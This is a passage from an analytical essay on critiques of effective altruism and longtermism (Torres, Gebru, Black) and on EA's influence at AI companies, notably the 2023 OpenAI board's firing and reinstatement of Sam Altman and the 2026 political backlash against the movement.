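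A thought experiment that Torres likes to cite is better evidence for Black's complaint. Yudkowsky asked whether it would be worse for one person to suffer fifty years of torture or for an unimaginably large number of people each to get a speck of dust in the eye. If the torture has badness T, each speck has badness s, and harms add up, then the specks are worse whenever the number of people exceeds T ÷ s. Yudkowsky chose the torture as the lesser harm. Most people instinctively reject this answer, and he was asking them to trust the sum over that instinct.

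A total of suffering doesn't show who bears the harm, so Black has a point about fairness. But everyone's pain counts equally in it, so it gives no reason to favour the rich or the clever. Effective altruists send money to poor countries partly because, by this kind of calculation, a dollar relieves more suffering there.

The better example of the inequality she feared comes from longtermism. *The toxic ideology of longtermism* cites an argument from the 2013 doctoral thesis of Nick Beckstead, who later ran the FTX Future Fund. Beckstead argued that, "other things being equal", saving lives in rich countries matters substantially more for humanity's future than saving lives in poor countries, because people in rich countries are more innovative and productive. The argument starts from concern for the far future, so it would not persuade someone who cared only about people alive today.

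### Torres's case against longtermism, and the replies

Torres says they left longtermism because they read scholars who weren't white men, found the philosophical arguments weaker than expected, and studied utopian movements that had turned violent. They still favour long-term thinking about issues such as nuclear waste and the climate, but reject a duty to fill the universe with as many happy people as possible.

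The main argument is about scale. About 1.3 billion people live in what researchers call multidimensional poverty. Suppose that lifting one of them out of it is worth as much as creating a whole future life, and that a project has probability p of securing 10⁵⁸ lives. The project beats ending poverty whenever

p > (1.3 × 10⁹) ÷ 10⁵⁸ = 1.3 × 10⁻⁴⁹

Almost any fantasy passes that test. Torres fears that believers will therefore treat present disasters as trivial, and quotes Bostrom's description of the worst events of the past century as "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". Torres also asks what means are ruled out if the goal is utopia and the end justifies the means.

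Brennan replies that hardly anyone behaves this way. Most longtermist philosophers see tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs as a paradox to escape, and the people who have reorganised their lives around AI risk think the danger is likely and near. Large funders also split their money between present and future causes. On this view, Torres and the longtermists disagree mainly about the factual question of how dangerous AI is. That seems right about most of the people Brennan describes. Bankman-Fried is the obvious difficult case, though nobody has shown that he committed fraud because of a calculation about future lives.

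*Against TESCREALISM* objects to the grouping itself. It imagines an opponent of democracy who groups it with fascism and communism as "Demotism", because all three claim to rule for the people, and then condemns democracy for the deaths the other two caused. The post argues that eugenics among a movement's intellectual ancestors can't show that the movement's malaria nets are a bad idea. This is the most effective reply to the TESCREAL argument because it would hold even if Gebru and Torres had every historical detail right.

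Gebru and Torres respond that the discriminatory attitudes persist, so their argument doesn't rest on ancestry alone. As evidence, they cite objectionable statements by prominent figures and leading longtermists' approval of Charles Murray, who is known for his claims about race and IQ. If the attitudes do persist, the history is relevant. But their claim also concerns how common such attitudes are among thousands of people, which quotations from leaders can't settle.

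Torres has since become less careful to make an exception for people who work on poverty. In *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, Torres (2026) calls effective altruism as a whole "a dangerous cult". The article begins with the behavior of the movement's leaders, including their support for Bankman-Fried and the purchase of an $18.5 million mansion in Oxfordshire. Those charges concern one movement and its money, and they don't depend on the acronym.

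## Influence on AI companies and policy

Effective altruists could influence AI by sitting on a company's board, joining its staff, funding research, spreading ideas that its leaders adopt, or lobbying governments. They could do so without sharing an ideology with anyone else in the technology industry.

Some forms of influence are much easier to document than others. Directors can vote to dismiss a chief executive, and the result is soon public. One employee can resign or refuse a task, but that rarely changes much unless colleagues do the same. Donors help decide which research happens, and many publish their grants. Lobbyists often have to register. Ideas are the hardest to trace, because an executive who fears AI may have picked up that fear almost anywhere.

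Black mostly documents ideas and personal connections. She mentions one board seat, saying on Tech Won't Save Us that Shivon Zilis, the mother of Musk's twins, had been on the board of OpenAI. That connects the board to Musk, but Black offers nothing that connects Zilis to effective altruism. The evidence about money comes from the funders and other reporters. Nothing Black has published outside a paywall shows effective altruists lobbying a government.

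### The interview with Sam Altman

Black interviewed Altman for the profile Insider published in spring 2023, a few months after ChatGPT made OpenAI famous. She told Tech Won't Save Us that he had surprised her by more or less agreeing that technology companies shouldn't rule society, and by "begging for more regulation around AI".

Black was less happy with the rest of the conversation. She argued to Altman that people with so much power should behave a little like politicians, by explaining their plans and listening to the response. She asked him to imagine an average American, such as a mother of three in her forties who earns $50,000 a year, and to tell her what her life might look like in ten years, including whether she would still have a job and whether her children would still go to school. Black asked in several ways, and by her account "he just had no answer".

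Nobody could have answered Black's question with much confidence, and "I don't know" would have been better than an invented forecast. But OpenAI was already promising that AI would change the world and bring "radical abundance". Black's complaint seems fair, because someone who can't say whether the woman will have a job is in a poor position to promise that she will be better off. Marx also recalled from the profile that Altman hadn't been to a grocery store in four or five years. That detail is memorable, but many people who buy their own groceries couldn't have answered the question either.

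Black compared the situation with AI to the early years of social media. When she first used Instagram, she couldn't see how it would make money, since all she did was post pictures. She believes the industry's leaders understood what they were building and the public did not, and she wants AI companies to explain the risks before people come to depend on their products. Most of the risks she raised were near-term: lost jobs, fake videos during an election, and teenagers who would rather talk to a chatbot than to their friends.

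Black shares some of the fear that drives AI safety research, even though she finds the values of many longtermists alien. She said that talking to anyone in AI who knows the subject leaves her "petrified", and that she always adds "unless it kills us all" to the industry's promises.

Black also had little faith in Washington. AI executives had recently met Joe Biden and Kamala Harris at the White House, and she doubted that the meeting had achieved anything. She said Biden stopped in for three minutes for a photo opportunity, and that it felt "just for show". This was her impression, and she cited nobody who had been in the room. Biden signed an executive order on AI that October, but that doesn't show that the meeting helped. The meeting is mainly evidence of the companies' access to government, not of effective altruism's.

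### The firing of Altman

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, and he got his job back within days. Black and Paris Martineau recounted that week in "From King to Exile to King Again". The article's free opening on The Information doesn't mention effective altruism, so non-subscribers can't tell what part, if any, the reporters thought the movement had played.

The opening describes the afternoon before the firing, when Altman appeared at a business summit in San Francisco. The moderator, Laurene Powell Jobs, asked whether the rapid development of AI could lead to "human catastrophe". Altman thought some of the critics' safety concerns were misguided. He said the industry would eventually need stricter rules, but that "the current models are fine" and the next couple of generations probably would be too.

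Altman's answer in November was very different from begging for regulation. He may have meant the same thing in the spring, if the rules he wanted then were for much more powerful systems that didn't exist yet. But anyone who had read only that he favoured regulation would have expected a different answer.

The OpenAI board that fired Sam Altman had six members. Three worked for the company: Altman, its president Greg Brockman and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The others were Helen Toner, an AI policy expert at Georgetown University, Tasha McCauley, an entrepreneur, and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora. According to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*, Toner and McCauley had worked in the effective altruism movement. The board governed the nonprofit that controlled the company, and its job was to put safe development ahead of profit.

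Many people concluded that effective altruists had staged a revolt at OpenAI. The Columbia Journalism Review set out this theory in *What the chaos at OpenAI says about the future of the industry* (2023). On this account, Altman was raising as much money as he could to speed up OpenAI's research, while Toner wanted to slow down for fear of creating something dangerous. She had co-written a paper that Altman reportedly found too critical of OpenAI and too kind to its competitor Anthropic. He allegedly tried to remove her from the board, and she and Sutskever took this as proof that he wasn't acting in OpenAI's best interests.

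OpenAI's staff wrote in an open letter that the board had told the company's leaders that allowing OpenAI to be destroyed would be "consistent with" its mission. This remark fits the theory particularly well, but the people who signed the letter wanted Altman back, so they had a reason to make the directors look like fanatics. Even if the directors did say it, they didn't need effective altruism to believe it, because OpenAI's founders had set up the nonprofit so that its directors could put the mission before the business.

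The voting also makes the theory less convincing. If a dismissal needed a majority of the six directors, it took four votes, and Altman and Brockman were the least likely to vote for it. Toner or McCauley could have blocked it by refusing, which would have split the board three to three. But so could Sutskever or D'Angelo, and Platformer didn't connect either of them with the movement.

Toner explained Altman's firing in a podcast interview in May 2024. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) reports that she denied that a technological advance had frightened the board, despite rumours about a research project called Q\*, which could supposedly do basic mathematics. She said that Altman had spent years withholding information, misrepresenting what was happening at the company and "in some cases outright lying to the board". According to Toner, the directors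 learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter, and Altman had an innocent-sounding explanation whenever they raised a concern. She said that after her paper came out, he lied to other directors to get her off the board, when they were already seriously discussing whether to fire him. All four who voted against him had decided that they couldn't believe what he told them.

Toner lost the fight and had an obvious reason to prefer this version, but she didn't make it up afterwards. The board's first public statement had already accused Altman of being "not consistently candid". Emmett Shear, the interim chief executive, wrote that the directors had not removed him over "any specific disagreement on safety". Sutskever had also sent the other directors memos accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. Hetzner points to two other people with grievances against OpenAI, but their complaints support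 Toner's account less. Jan Leike, who had co-led a safety team there, complained mainly that safety had come second to "shiny products". The actress Scarlett Johansson suspected OpenAI of imitating her voice, which the company denied.

The explanations overlap, though. Sutskever told staff the day after the firing that it had been necessary to make sure OpenAI's technology would benefit all of humanity, and he had accused Altman in his memos of deceiving the board about safety procedures and other matters. Altman was also trying to raise billions of dollars for a new chip company, which might have sped up AI development everywhere. A director who thought AI could kill everyone would worry more about these things than one who didn't. Effective altruism probably made Toner and McCauley less willing to put up with a chief executive they distrusted, but it explains much less about why Sutskever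 and D'Angelo distrusted him too.

The directors' formal power proved weak. More than 95 per cent of employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, a major investor, offered Altman and Brockman a new research division to run. Altman returned, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. The technology analyst Benedict Evans, whom CJR quoted, thought an attempt to slow AI down would end up accelerating it.

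Safety staff at OpenAI also lost influence. Leike resigned in May 2024, saying that management hadn't given his team the promised resources, and then joined Anthropic. OpenAI disbanded the team. Few other employees spoke up, but their silence isn't good evidence that they were content, because OpenAI's exit agreements threatened departing staff with the loss of their shares if they criticised the company. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken anyone's shares back, that he hadn't known about the clause and that it embarrassed him.

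Drawing on their time on the board, Toner and McCauley wrote in The Economist that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". If they are right, putting careful people on a company's board won't be enough to make the company careful, and people who want to slow AI down will have to persuade governments to help.

### Black's other work on AI

Black's interview with Runway's Cristóbal Valenzuela, *‘Not Everyone Is Trying to Build God’* (2023), came out three months before Altman's firing. Its opening, which survives in an unofficial repost, is more about Valenzuela and his company's funding than about doomerism. Black visited Runway's calm New York office in late July and contrasted it with the "funding frenzy" around the company. Runway had just raised $141 million at a valuation of $1.5 billion, three times its valuation five months earlier. When Black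 asked who in technology inspired him most, Valenzuela named the Chilean poet Nicanor Parra. Black thought his software had "a lot more disruptive power than any poem".

The headline quotation, "Not everyone is trying to build God", sounds like an attempt to separate Runway from companies that want to build AGI. The distinction is reasonable, since the obvious worries about a video generator are lost film jobs and faked footage. But Valenzuela also had a product to sell, and fears about AI ending the world may make customers less inclined to buy it.

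Most of Black's later headlines about AI are on other subjects. One piece covered actors and other stars who license digital copies of themselves, and another covered Microsoft's partnership with Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. The Information also published her "How the World Plans to Stop American AI Domination". She discussed Altman again in an episode of Marx's podcast, Tech Won't Save Us, for paying subscribers. The episode's Patreon preview, titled "Sam Altman's Self-Serving AGI Future", is too short to show whether effective altruism came up.

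Black's headlines on government seem to be mostly about people outside effective altruism. The Information published her "Inside the DOGE Recruitment Drive", about the cost-cutting body that Musk led in Donald Trump's second administration. This is a case of influence through staff, but the recruits came to work for Musk, and nothing in the headline suggests that any were effective altruists.

### The dispute over effective altruism in 2026

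Other journalists, Nolan and Forlini (2026), report in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that effective altruism had become a favourite target of the Trump administration by September 2026. The Department of War posted "Americanism, not effective altruism". Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, accused the movement of "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, called its ideology "dangerous". The officials had a practical reason to attack the movement, because many effective altruists work on safety at the leading AI companies and the administration was trying to prevent regulation that might help China catch up or hurt the stock market. The movement was also easy to caricature as an elite because its members were mostly young, white, male, left-leaning and highly educated, according to a 2024 survey.

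The attacks don't seem to have made the public less afraid. In a Politico poll, 63 per cent of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also given loud warnings that month, and Trump quickly rejected the idea of an international slowdown. Discrediting effective altruism doesn't address a worry that so many people outside the movement now share, whatever part the movement played in spreading it.

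Other critics think the movement is too friendly to the companies. Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement is also too open to handing the future to AI, and that humanists should take the lead instead. Anthropic shows why the charge of friendliness is plausible. Two of its co-founders, Amodei and his sister Daniela, once lived in a group house with Holden Karnofsky, an early leader of effective altruism whom Daniela later married. People who join an AI company to make it safer also help it build AI, and if they own shares, they lose money when the company slows down. But close ties don't always make people obedient. Toner and McCauley put one of the world's most valuable start-ups at risk when they voted to dismiss Altman, and they lost because so many people wanted him back.
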